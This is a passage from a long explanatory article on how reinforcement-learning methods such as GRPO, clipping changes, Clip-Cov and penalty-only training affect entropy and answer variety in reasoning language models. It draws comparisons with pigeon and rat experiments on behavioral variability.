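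On two of the harder tests, the average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth epochs, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. This fits Cui's finding that most of the improvement comes early.

A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts may still fail to solve it in 256, though. If its chance of success on each attempt is 0.5%, it will get at least one right answer in eight about 4% of the time, and its pass@256 is only 72%. Chen and colleagues allow for this uncertainty in a second calculation, which starts by treating all values of p as equally likely. In that calculation, about 97% of the potential benefit lies in problems with no success in eight attempts, and about 3% in problems with one.

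The account also has to explain how overtraining on solved problems makes the model unable to solve others. If the model loses one of two correct methods for a problem, it can still solve that problem with the other. But the lost method might have been the only one that worked on a different problem, and because the model uses the same parameters for both problems, training on the first could stop it from using that method on the second. Chen and colleagues found that some problems became solvable early in training while a larger number later stopped being solvable, but they didn't trace individual methods from one problem to another.

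To test the account, they trained separate models on problems with zero, one, four or eight successes in eight attempts. Only training on the problems with zero successes raised pass@256 above the base model's level on the harder tests, and problems with more successes tended to produce larger declines. But the problems differed in the balance of penalties and rewards as well as in difficulty, since the answers ranged from all wrong, for problems with no successes, to all right, for problems with eight. Jin's results suggest that this balance could affect variety by itself.

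Stopping early gives cleaner evidence because it changes only the amount of training. With a method that gives less weight to correct answers, stopping after five epochs instead of 20 raised pass@256 on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 73.7% to 77.4% but lowered pass@1 from 38.5% to 36.3%. Late training therefore reduced the range of problems the model could solve, while making single answers somewhat more reliable.

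Chen and colleagues also tried weighting each problem by how much it could still add to pass@k. The resulting model matched or exceeded the base model's pass@256 on all four tests, but it too lost some accuracy on single attempts, scoring 37.1% at pass@1 on OlympiadBench compared with 39.6% for GRPO. The experiments used one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

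### The pigeons that had no need to vary

Schwartz's pigeons, like these models, could earn the same reward in many ways, and each bird settled on one dominant sequence. The factor p_i could explain how both narrowed. If a pigeon pecks one successful sequence on 70% of trials and another on 20%, it gets food for the first 3.5 times as often, so a small early preference could grow. Nobody has shown that a pigeon's response strengths follow the softmax formula, so the parallel is only suggestive.

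The starting preferences also have different sources. The pigeons probably settled on their usual sequence partly because it was easy to perform. A language model doesn't tire, and its starting preference comes from earlier training, which made one solution the most likely.

Pigeons can recover their variety more easily than language models can. Page and Neuringer's birds became variable again when the Lag 50 rule returned. A language model whose entropy has collapsed may hardly ever produce the alternatives that a new rule would reward. If a correct method has a probability of 1 in 10,000, it will appear in about one of every 1,250 groups of eight answers.

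## Changing the update rule to keep entropy up

The Lag 50 rule made Page and Neuringer's pigeons variable again by changing what earned food. Many of the remedies researchers proposed for language models in 2025 instead change the update, the calculation that turns rewards into new token probabilities. They leave the reward unchanged, so five copies of one correct solution still earn as much as five different ones.

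These methods therefore resemble adding noise to an animal's behavior more than rewarding the animal for varying it. Morris's pigeons varied their pecks more when the keys went dark for two seconds after each peck, although the rule for earning food stayed the same. Changing the update rule can likewise keep a model's choices more random without rewarding it for finding a different solution.

### The entropy bonus

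The simplest remedy adds entropy to the quantity that training maximizes:

objective = usual GRPO objective + α × H

Here H is policy entropy and α sets the size of the bonus. The bonus applies at every token, in both right and wrong answers. It changes the logit of option i in proportion to −p_i × (log p_i + H), which lowers the logits of options with a probability above exp(−H) and raises those of options below it. This makes the probabilities more even.

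In the earlier example, a model gave a common correct answer 70% of the time, a rarer correct answer 20% and a wrong answer 10%. Its entropy was 0.80 nats, so the dividing line is exp(−0.80), or 45%. A small bonus makes the common answer less likely and raises the probabilities of the rarer correct answer and the wrong answer by almost the same proportion. The bonus rewards evenly spread probabilities, regardless of how much the answers differ from one another.

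The size of the bonus is hard to set. Jin and colleagues note that a large α makes entropy climb rapidly and a small one has no effect. *Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a run with a fixed bonus in which entropy spiked after step 1,500. An adaptive version raises α slightly after each step where entropy is below a target, lowers it after each step where entropy is above, and switches the bonus off whenever entropy is above the target. Jin and colleagues used this version to show that a model could improve without losing its entropy.

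### The two clipping limits

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raises the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28%. The change affects only tokens with a positive advantage whose probability has risen by 20% since sampling. These are mostly rare tokens, with an average probability below 20% in the DAPO team's runs.

A token that starts at 1% can now reach 1.28% in one batch of answers before reinforcement stops, instead of 1.2%. This small difference compounds, so a token that rose to the limit in each of ten batches would reach 12% instead of 6%. The team left the lower limit at 20% because loosening it would let training push rare tokens toward zero.

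The higher limit raised the score of Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024 from 36% to 38%. The complete recipe raised it from 30% to 50%. The largest single gain, eight points, came from replacing prompts whose answers were all right or all wrong.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains why the two limits have opposite effects. Suppose one token has a probability of 95% and all the others share 5%. If an update lowers the main token to 94%, the others rise to 6% in total, a gain of 20%. If an update raises it to 96%, they fall to 4%, a loss of 20%. The main token's probability changes by only about 1% in either case, so the tokens that reach either limit are mostly rare ones.

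Once a rare token reaches the upper limit, it stops gaining probability when its answer is rewarded. Those gains would have raised entropy, so the upper limit lowers it. The lower limit raises entropy because it stops rare tokens from losing more probability when their answers fail.

The argument depends on one token usually being much more likely than the others. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the most likely token had a probability of at least 90% at 78% of positions before training and at 92% of positions after 360 steps. When Park and colleagues trained a model with random initial weights, whose token probabilities were nearly equal, clipping had no consistent effect on entropy.

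To separate the effect of clipping from that of learning, they also trained models on random rewards. Without clipping, the upward and downward pushes should cancel on average. With both limits at 20%, entropy still fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. They then copied a model after one update and gave the copies the same second update with neither limit, only one of them, or both. The lower limit alone raised entropy by 0.0005 nats, and the upper limit alone lowered it by 0.0016 nats. This test used AdamW and real GRPO advantages, so the effect doesn't depend on the simplified updates in their proofs.

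With real rewards, removing the upper limit raised the average pass@32 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 53.5% to 58.5%, while its average accuracy hardly changed (38.0% and 38.2%). Removing the lower limit reduced pass@32 to 50.2% and accuracy to 35.6%. These are averages over three training runs. Entropy fell even without the upper limit, because training on real rewards also removes wrong answers.

Raising entropy by tightening the lower limit does not always help. When Jin and colleagues tightened the limit from 20% to 12%, their model finished with an entropy of 0.047 nats instead of 0.018, but its average score on mathematics fell from 45.0% to 42.2% and its pass@64 from 71.3% to 69.4%. Some of the rare tokens that the tighter limit protected were presumably mistakes.

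### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Ganqu Cui and colleagues proposed two more selective methods in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. Both use their finding that entropy falls when likely tokens have high advantages. For each token, the methods subtract the batch averages from its log probability and its advantage, then multiply the two differences. The product is large for a likely token in a right answer, and also for an unlikely token in a wrong answer, because both differences are then negative. Updates to both kinds of token tend to lower entropy.

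Clip-Cov randomly picks a few tokens whose product falls within a set range and leaves them out of the update, which Cao and colleagues write as setting their contribution to zero. KL-Cov instead adds a penalty for moving the tokens with the largest products away from their earlier probabilities. The penalty is a KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Their probabilities can still change, but by less.

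The settings in *What Broke & Why* leave out only two tokens in every 10,000. So few tokens can matter because the covariance is concentrated in a small share of them. By Cui's measurements at the first training step, the top 0.02% of tokens would make up about 38% of the total covariance.

Researchers disagree about how well this ranking identifies the tokens responsible. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, compared Cui's estimate with the actual changes in entropy during GRPO training and found almost no correlation (at most 0.08) in three models. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* reports that covariance predicted the direction of change in 42 of 44 intervals between saved versions of a model. The results probably differ because the second test used the measured change in every logit. Clip-Cov has to choose its tokens before the update, using only their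 probabilities and advantages, so its ranking can be rough even if the formula is accurate.

### An entropy term in the advantage

Cheng and colleagues change the advantage of each token according to how uncertain the model was when it chose that token:

new advantage = A + min(α × H, |A| / κ)

A is the ordinary advantage and H is the entropy at that token. For GRPO, α is 0.4 and κ is 2, so the extra term is at most half the size of the advantage.

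In the earlier group of five answers, each right answer had an advantage of +0.82 and each wrong one −1.22. At a token with an entropy of 1.2 nats, the advantages become about +1.23 and −0.74. At a token with an entropy of 0.1 nats, each changes by only 0.04. The term therefore mainly affects points where the model is uncertain. Cheng and colleagues found that these often include words such as "first", "because" and "however", and sentences in which the model checks its work.

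Unlike the other methods, this one does not slow the fall in entropy. A larger advantage makes the chosen token more likely, so the model is less uncertain when it next reaches a similar point. After 2,000 steps, entropy was 0.17 nats with the term and 0.34 without it. Both runs used DAPO's higher upper limit, and in a run without the higher limit, entropy fell to 0.03. Hao and colleagues explain that uncertain tokens have the largest entropy changes, so giving them larger advantages can speed up a fall that has already begun.

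Cheng and colleagues wanted longer and more careful reasoning rather than more randomness, and they partly succeeded. On Qwen2.5-7B, adding the term to GRPO raised pass@256 from 46.7% to 56.7% on AIME 2024 and from 50.0% to 53.3% on AIME 2025, and raised pass@1 by about one point on each. Pass@256 rose even though entropy was lower, but on AIME 2024 it remained below the base model's 66.7%.

### Published comparisons

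verl's *Recipe* (2025), which Cui and colleagues wrote for users of the training software verl, gives their scores on seven mathematics tests. The published averages don't match the plain averages of the seven scores, so the table shows both.

| Method | 7B, published | 7B, plain | 32B, published | 32B, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 39.1 | 45.8 | 45.2 |
| Higher upper limit | 38.8 | 39.8 | 47.2 | 46.5 |
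| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 41.7 | 50.3 | 50.6 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 41.1 | 52.2 | 51.6 |

The methods made little difference to Qwen2.5-7B, and whether Clip-Cov or KL-Cov comes first depends on which average is used. On Qwen2.5-32B, KL-Cov beat GRPO by 6.4 points on both averages. About two-thirds of that gain came from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which have only 30 problems each. When GRPO's entropy had leveled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times higher.

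Larger models don't always benefit more. Hao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B and got an average of 42.9% with GRPO, 41.2% with Clip-Cov and 41.0% with Cheng's term. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, every method discussed so far scored within 1.5 points of GRPO's 44.2%. Their own method, STEER, did better on both models, averaging 45.2% on the larger one and 48.6% on the smaller one. STEER estimates how much each token's update will change entropy, in either direction, and reduces the weight of tokens with large estimated changes to as little as 70%.

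Jin and colleagues also compared the methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained it only on mathematics but tested it on programming problems as well. They included a control that left out a small random selection of tokens with positive advantages.

| Method | Final entropy (nats) | Mathematics, average score | Mathematics, pass@64 | Programming, average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 12.4% |
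| Adaptive bonus, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1% | 72.1% | 7.2% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.366 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 6.3% |
| Higher upper limit | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 5.9% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 7.9% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 7.6% |
| Cheng's term | 0.017 | 45.5% | 71.0% | 11.8% |
| Random selection | 0.058 | 44.9% | 73.1% | 8.8% |

The methods that kept entropy up also raised pass@64 by one to five points, but they did not raise the average score. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with 15 combinations of clipping limits and similarly found that entropy was closely associated with pass@32 but had no clear relation to average accuracy.

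The random control matched Clip-Cov's average score and produced part of its gain in pass@64. Much of Clip-Cov's effect may therefore come from reinforcing successful answers a little less, regardless of which tokens it leaves out.

The models with more entropy scored clearly worse on programming problems, even though pass@64 on those problems differed by less than four points across these runs. They could solve about as many problems in 64 attempts as the other models, but were less reliable on each attempt.

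### Too much entropy

Training can also stall when entropy rises too far. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, call this entropy explosion. When they trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO's higher upper limit, entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80. After step 100 it stayed high and unstable, while accuracy stopped improving.

The extra randomness didn't bring more varied reasoning. Early in training, the model's most uncertain tokens included words such as "wait" and "perhaps", but by step 80 they were mostly formulaic ones such as "so" and "let". Changing the limit helped only slightly, and its progress still leveled off. The model scored 32.3% on AIME 2024 with a limit of 20%, 40.6% with 26% and 39.7% with 28%.

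Most of the rise in entropy came from answers with negative advantages. Wu and colleagues reduced the influence of these answers by replacing the group average that is subtracted from each reward. If no more than 60% of a group's answers were right, they subtracted 0, so wrong answers had no effect and training reinforced the right ones. If more than 60% were right, they subtracted 1, so right answers had no effect and training only discouraged the wrong ones. About 80% of all answers then had an advantage of zero. Entropy stabilized, and pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 39.7% to 48.2%, while pass@16 barely changed.

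In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Song Yu, Li Li and Zhenming Wu tested more broadly whether entropy indicates how well a method works. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters using six methods. The methods' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. On the 3B model, Clip-Cov had one of the lowest final entropies and the best average accuracy. GTPO drove entropy close to zero in the first quarter of training, but the 7B model trained with it still scored 71.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, compared with 71.8% for GRPO.

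One reason is that much of the entropy is in wrong answers. In all 12 trained models, entropy per token was higher in wrong answers than in right ones. The difference remained when the researchers compared right and wrong answers to the same problems, although it was statistically clear in only 10 of the 12 models. A method that keeps entropy up may therefore mostly preserve uncertainty in wrong answers.

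The researchers also sorted correct solutions by strategy and calculated how much of the base model's variety of strategies remained after training. Every method lost some, and GTPO lost the most, keeping 84% on the 3B model and 86% on the 7B model. GTPO also had the lowest pass@64 on both models. Methods that kept more of this variety tended to have a higher pass@64, but the comparison covers only five or six methods per model, each trained once.

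In one of those runs, the 7B model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. (The main results list 72.8% for step 3,600, with no explanation of the difference.) Its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share that contained a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once nearly every answer failed, most groups gave no learning signal. Clip-Cov could not restore that signal because it only leaves out updates. One run isn't enough to tell whether Clip-Cov caused the failure.

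Clip-Cov worked better in the search agent described in *What Broke & Why*. Several other attempts to control entropy had failed, but Clip-Cov kept entropy within a narrow range as it drifted down from about 0.73 to 0.64. Accuracy on the simplest type of question, which needs only one search step, improved as entropy fell.

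## Training on wrong answers only, and withholding food from rats

GRPO makes right answers more likely and wrong answers less likely in the same update, so it is hard to tell which change reduces entropy. Zhu and colleagues separated the two by training some models only on their right answers and others only on their wrong ones. The models trained only on wrong answers kept most of their variety. In the closest animal experiment, from 2001, Neuringer, Kornell and Olufs stopped rewarding trained rats with food and recorded which sequences of responses the rats kept producing.

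### One half of the update at a time

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 7,500 competition problems from the MATH collection. In each round, the model wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 problems, and a program scored right answers +1 and wrong ones −1. The correct-only run discarded the wrong answers, and the wrong-only run discarded the right ones. Neither run subtracted the average score, because the remaining scores were all equal and subtracting their average would have made them zero. Every run included the same very small entropy bonus.

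The table gives the results on three tests, in percent. The method in the last row trains on both right and wrong answers but gives right ones a tenth of the weight.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
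| Correct only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Right answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Correct-only training raised pass@1 on all three tests, but Zhu and colleagues report that the model fell below the base model once k exceeded 8, though the exact point varied by test. On MATH the model was behind by k = 4, while on AIME 2025 the two stayed close up to k = 256, where they differed by one problem out of 30. The clearest evidence is from MATH, where the base model failed on 3.1% of the problems with 256 attempts and the correct-only model failed on 8.8%.

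The wrong-only model was almost as accurate as the GRPO model on single attempts, although training never rewarded it for a right answer. It also matched or beat the base model at every k. Its entropy on test problems stayed close to the base model's, while the correct-only model's entropy dropped quickly and the GRPO model's fell more gradually. Jin and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they removed positive or negative advantages from GRPO.

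The second model, Qwen3-4B, can answer with or without a long stretch of reasoning, which its developers call thinking mode. The researchers trained it with this mode off. Wrong-only training brought the model to 94.0% at pass@1 on MATH, close to the 94.5% it scored in thinking mode before the experiment. GRPO did about as well. Correct-only training brought no improvement and clearly lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23. The model already had the skill to solve these problems, but rewarding the answers it usually gave without thinking mode didn't bring that skill out.

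### Where the probability goes

Zhu and colleagues explain the difference by working out how one sampled token affects the logits of all the others. If the sampled token has probability s and another token has probability p, their logits change in proportion to these amounts:

| Answer | Sampled token | Each other token |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +s(1 − s) | −s × p |
| Wrong | −s(1 − s) | +s × p |

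(The training software also divides by the sampled token's earlier probability. In the first update, this removes the factor s from every entry, but the relative sizes stay the same.)

After a wrong answer, each alternative's logit rises in proportion to the probability the model already gave it. The logit of a token at 20% rises a thousand times as much as that of a token at 0.02%, so nonsense gains very little. An entropy bonus, by contrast, can raise a token just for being unlikely. The factor (1 − s) also keeps the penalty small for tokens the model is nearly certain of, which are often ordinary grammar that happened to appear in a wrong solution.

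The next table applies one step of size 1 to three imaginary tokens.

| Token | Before | After rewarding A | After penalizing A | After penalizing C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 76.4% | 62.7% | 71.8% |
| B | 20% | 15.4% | 25.4% | 19.5% |
| C | 10% | 8.2% | 11.9% | 8.7% |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

Penalizing A lowers its probability by about 7 percentage points, and nearly three-quarters of that goes to B. The alternatives keep their order, and B's lead over C grows slightly. Rewarding A lowers B's probability more than C's, which is harmful if B begins another correct solution and C begins a mistake.

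Cui's covariance formula predicts that penalizing the likely token A raises entropy and penalizing the unlikely token C lowers it. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this in training. Strengthening the penalties on the most likely fifth of tokens in wrong answers raised entropy, and strengthening them on the least likely fifth lowered it.

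Training only on correct answers and training only on wrong answers have the same goal, because the chance of a wrong answer is 1 minus the chance of a right one. If training could average over every possible answer, the two methods would make identical updates. The difference between them must come from practical details, above all from working with a few samples at a time.

Suppose a model already solves a problem every time, using algebra on 70% of attempts and geometry on 30%. On average, correct-only training would not change these shares. But a group of eight might contain seven algebraic answers, and the update would then favor algebra. That makes algebra more likely in the next group, so chance imbalances can build up until geometry almost disappears. Wrong-only training makes no update here because there are no wrong answers, and GRPO makes none because all the scores are equal.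 This drift can't fully explain the narrowing, since Jin's model also narrowed when it learned only from GRPO's positive advantages, which are zero for a problem the model always solves.

### Rats that stopped earning food

In the 2001 experiment, rats could press a lever on either side of the food dispenser or push a key at the back of the chamber. Each trial consisted of three responses, so there were 27 possible sequences. One group earned food only for pressing the left lever, then the key, then the right lever. A second group had to vary its sequences to earn food, under a threshold schedule. A third, yoked group received food as often as the second, whatever sequences it produced.

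Neuringer, Kornell and Olufs put the key far from the food so that some sequences would be much less convenient than others. Even the varying rats would then have preferences, and the researchers could detect a change in either direction. By the end of training, the repeating rats mostly produced their one sequence. The yoked rats favored easy sequences, such as three presses of the same lever. The varying rats spread their responses most widely but seldom finished on the distant key.

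The researchers then withheld all food for four sessions. Responding fell to low levels in all three groups, but the most common sequences stayed the most common. The rarest sequences made up a slightly larger share of the total than before. The rats mostly kept doing what had worked before and occasionally did something very different. Schwartz had also found in 1981 that pigeons kept their dominant sequences when food was withheld, even as they pecked less and less.

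Extinction can disturb preferences more than this. Benavides, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, trained six rats on a row of five levers, but only the middle lever produced condensed milk. They then withheld the milk for six sessions in a chamber with a different smell and appearance. The entropy of the rats' lever choices rose from 0.1–1.3 bits to 1.1–2 bits. An even spread over five levers would give 2.3 bits. By the end, most of the rats pressed the middle lever less than once every two minutes.

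When the rats returned to the original chamber, still without milk, their choices became less variable. Most rats' choices were closer to their pattern in training than to their pattern at the end of extinction, so the old preferences had weakened but not disappeared. The change of chamber may have caused some of the extra variety. Entropy estimates are also less reliable when an animal responds so rarely. Benavides and colleagues pooled the sessions in each phase to reduce this problem.

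Withholding food from rats and penalizing a model's wrong answers both loosen behavior, but earlier preferences still largely determine what the learner does instead. The evidence is more direct for the rats, because the researchers counted every sequence before and after they withheld food. Zhu and colleagues didn't list the model's solution methods, so the formulas, the steady entropy and the high pass@256 are only indirect evidence that its preferences survived. In the 2001 experiment, the rarest sequences became more frequent relative to the others, whereas a single penalty on a model raises the probability of its favored alternatives most.

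### Penalties are not extinction

A score of −1 is less like extinction than like punishment, in which an unpleasant consequence makes a behavior less likely. Zhu and colleagues call training on wrong answers only "negative reinforcement", but psychologists use that term for strengthening a behavior by removing something unpleasant, as when a rat presses a lever to switch off a shock.

Real extinction would mean scoring every answer 0. In Zhu's setup, a score of 0 produces no update, and GRPO would skip the problem because all the scores are equal, so the model would keep answering as before. A rat changes its behavior when food stops because it has learned to expect food. The nearest equivalent to that expectation is in PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict the reward. If rewards stopped, that network would keep predicting them for a while, and the model's usual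 answers would score below its predictions.

Extinction also removes the reward for every response, while wrong-only training doesn't penalize right answers. In that respect, wrong-only training is more like a lag schedule, which withholds food only when the animal repeats a recent response, though this may or may not be how lag schedules produce variety.

The most important difference is that a rat can stop responding and groom or sleep instead. The extra variety from extinction ends when the rat stops, usually within a few sessions. A model has to choose a token at every step, so any probability that one token loses must go to the others. Wrong-only training can continue for as long as the model makes mistakes, and each penalty moves more probability away from what the model used to write. Zhu and colleagues found that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates, but not when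 they included right answers at one-tenth weight.

### Results with other models

Zhu's experiments used two Qwen models that were already good at mathematics. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with three models and a different set of problems, using DAPO as the baseline that trains on both right and wrong answers.

- **Qwen2.5-Math-7B:** either half alone improved the model, but less than DAPO did. Wrong-only training matched DAPO at pass@32 without beating it.
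- **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B**, which had learned to reason by imitating a larger model: either half alone made its reasoning worse, and the damage grew as training continued.
- **Qwen3-8B-Base**, a general model: with wrong answers only, its score went up and down without lasting progress, and it eventually produced garbled text. With right answers only, its score fell sharply and later recovered as the model learned to guess answers without working them out.

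Tang and colleagues conclude that the benefit Zhu reported is limited to certain models. The garbled text also shows that the protection the formulas seem to offer is limited. One penalty raises an unlikely token's probability very little, but repeated penalties on the likely tokens can eventually allow irrelevant ones to appear.

They also measured how many of the short word sequences in a model's answers had never appeared in its earlier answers. Wrong-only training produced the most new sequences and correct-only training the fewest. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that wrong answers help a model discover new ways of reasoning, whereas Zhu and colleagues think penalties refine what the model already knows. The measure can't settle the question, because new wording isn't necessarily a new method, and garbled text would also count as new.

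Both teams got good results by training on both right and wrong answers and giving the wrong ones more weight. Tang and colleagues tried several weightings on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that the ratio between the two weights mattered more than their absolute sizes. Their best run gave right answers half the weight of wrong ones, while Zhu's version gave them a tenth. Zhu's weighting still did better than GRPO and DAPO on all three models Tang's team tested, by an average of one to three points over five tests.

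### Different treatment for right and wrong answers

Changing the balance between the two halves treats all right answers alike. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, also account for how likely each answer was. They reason that variety is useful only among right answers, so training should increase entropy among them and reduce it among wrong ones.

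They trace the loss of variety to two biases. A likely right answer is more likely to appear in the sample and earn a reward, which they call selection bias. It also gains more probability when it is rewarded, which they call reinforcement bias. In their proof, reinforcement bias doesn't change the proportions among right answers, because all their probabilities grow by the same factor, as in Mroueh's idealized GRPO. In this simplified setting, only selection bias makes some right answers less likely relative to others.

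Their remedy adjusts the GRPO advantage A of each answer:

right answer: A − γp × log π

wrong answer: A + γn × log π

Here π is the probability of the whole answer, γp scales the bonus for right answers, and γn scales the extra penalty for wrong ones. Because log π is more negative for less likely answers, both adjustments are larger for them. In one experiment, γp was 0.03 and γn was 0.01. A right answer with a log probability of −20 would then gain 0.6, and one with −40 would gain 1.2. Wrong answers with the same log probabilities would lose an extra 0.2 and 0.4. Longer answers usually have lower probabilities, so the formula as written also favors long right answers over short ones.

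On mathematics, the method beat GRPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points at pass@1 and by 0.5 to 6.7 points at pass@64, depending on the model and the test. Gai and colleagues also found that GRPO scored 9.5 points above the base model at pass@1 but 3.8 points below it at pass@8192, where their own method was still 1.6 points above it. Using both adjustments worked better than using either alone.

They also suggest why an ordinary entropy bonus helps in some experiments and hurts in others. They counted the different correct solutions to 200 problems from each of four tasks, then measured how the bonus changed pass@8. The tasks included Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about who is lying, and Countdown, in which the solver writes an equation that uses the given numbers to reach a target.

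| Task | Average number of correct solutions | Effect of an entropy bonus on pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

The bonus helped on tasks with many correct solutions. On tasks with few, most of the added variety was probably mistakes. There were only four tasks, and they differ in more than their number of solutions, but the order is what the explanation predicts.

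Gai and colleagues' method of removing entropy from wrong answers is compatible with Zhu's finding that learning from wrong answers kept entropy up. The method still penalizes every wrong answer, but it shifts more of the penalty onto the unlikely ones, which tends to lower entropy, as the example with token C showed.

Tang and colleagues recommend the reverse. Their method increases the penalty on likely tokens in wrong answers early in training, then gradually returns it to normal, because keeping it high for too long can make performance collapse. On all three models, the method's average score was 3.3 to 4.6 points higher than DAPO's and 2.5 to 3.4 points higher than that of Zhu's weighting. Both teams give extra reward to unlikely right answers or to the unlikely tokens in them. Neither team tested the other's method, so it remains unclear which way of penalizing wrong answers is better.

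## Rewarding correct answers that differ from the rest

Another group of methods is designed to keep answers varied by giving less reward to copies of the same solution. Because each answer's reward depends on the other answers, these methods are the closest equivalent in language model training to a lag or threshold schedule.

### Eight answers and two methods

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a problem. Six are correct and use method A, one is correct and uses method B, and one is wrong. A plain reward gives 1 to each correct answer and 0 to the wrong one, so the average reward is 0.875. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, each correct answer has an advantage of +0.125, whichever method it uses, and the wrong one has −0.875.

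Dividing each right answer's reward by the number of right answers that share its method gives each A answer a reward of 1/6 and the B answer a reward of 1, and the average reward falls to 0.25. The advantages become −0.08 for each A answer, +0.75 for B and −0.25 for the wrong answer.

Method A now loses probability even though it was correct every time. With two correct methods in a group of eight, any method that appears more than four times loses probability, much as a threshold schedule stops rewarding a sequence when its share of responses exceeds the threshold.

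The table shows one large update for a model whose probabilities match the group. Each option's logit changes by the sum of its answers' advantages.

| Answer | Before | After plain reward | After divided reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, correct | 75.0% | 89.1% | 55.7% |
| Method B, correct | 12.5% | 8.0% | 32.4% |
| Wrong | 12.5% | 2.9% | 11.9% |

Plain reward removes most of the errors but also makes method B less likely. The divided reward preserves method B but barely reduces the errors, because most of the update moves probability from one correct method to the other.

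The total reward for a group now equals the number of different correct methods in it, so using a known method correctly more often adds nothing. A model that is always right but uses B only 5% of the time would earn an average of 1.34 per group. A model that uses each method 30% of the time would earn more, 1.88, even though it is wrong the other 40% of the time. A model that is always right and uses both methods equally would earn the most, 1.99, but a model in training may spend a long time far from that point.

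GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, object to diversity bonuses partly because a bonus can rank a varied, less accurate model above a more accurate one. They propose drawing the reward rule at random from several and scoring each group of answers by the best one under that rule. If each rule rewards one particular answer and all the rules are equally likely, the best policy uses all those answers equally often. In the example, with one rule for A and one for B, the average score is half the number of different correct methods in the group, so both measures would rank the two imaginary models in the same order.

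### Paying more for unlikely proofs

A trainer can use the model's own probabilities instead of identifying methods. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) did this with a model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step.

After training with plain GRPO, their model proved more theorems than the base model when given up to 16 attempts at each, but fewer when given several hundred. To find out why, they ranked the correct proofs in each group by how likely the model had been to write them, then checked which had become more likely by the end of training. The proofs that were already likely often had, but the least likely ones almost never did.

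Those are the proofs that matter for pass@k at large k. If a model has a 1 in 512 chance of proving a theorem, raising that chance by a fifth increases its pass@512 from 63% to 70%. But a group of 32 attempts, the size He and colleagues used, would include a correct proof of that theorem only about 6% of the time.

Their reward for a correct proof is

reward = 1 − 0.25 × (G − rank) / G

where G is the size of the group and rank runs from 0 for the most likely answer to G − 1 for the least likely. Wrong proofs earn 0. With 32 attempts, the most likely correct proof earns 0.75 and the least likely earns 0.99.

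This is much gentler than dividing by the number of copies. If the A answers are the six most likely in the group of eight and B is the least likely, the A answers have advantages between +0.01 and +0.16, B has +0.23 and the wrong answer has −0.74, so every correct answer still gains probability. In a group of 32, the most likely correct proofs start to lose probability only when about 28 of the attempts succeed.

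He and colleagues made one pass through 9,600 theorems and counted how many the model proved at least once:

| Training | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO, two passes over each batch | 8,008 |
| Reward for unlikely proofs | 8,023 |
| Reward for unlikely proofs, two passes | 8,065 |

On separate theorems, the reward raised pass@k substantially at large k but slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. The last three rows also used a stronger penalty for drifting from the base model. That penalty alone kept pass@k from getting worse but barely raised it above the base model's.

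Training twice on each batch worked nearly as well as the new reward but took longer. He and colleagues explain that high-probability proofs reach the clipping limit during the first pass, so the second pass mainly strengthens rare ones. Jin and colleagues found that more updates per batch reduced variety, but each of their updates used a different part of the batch.

### Counting final answers

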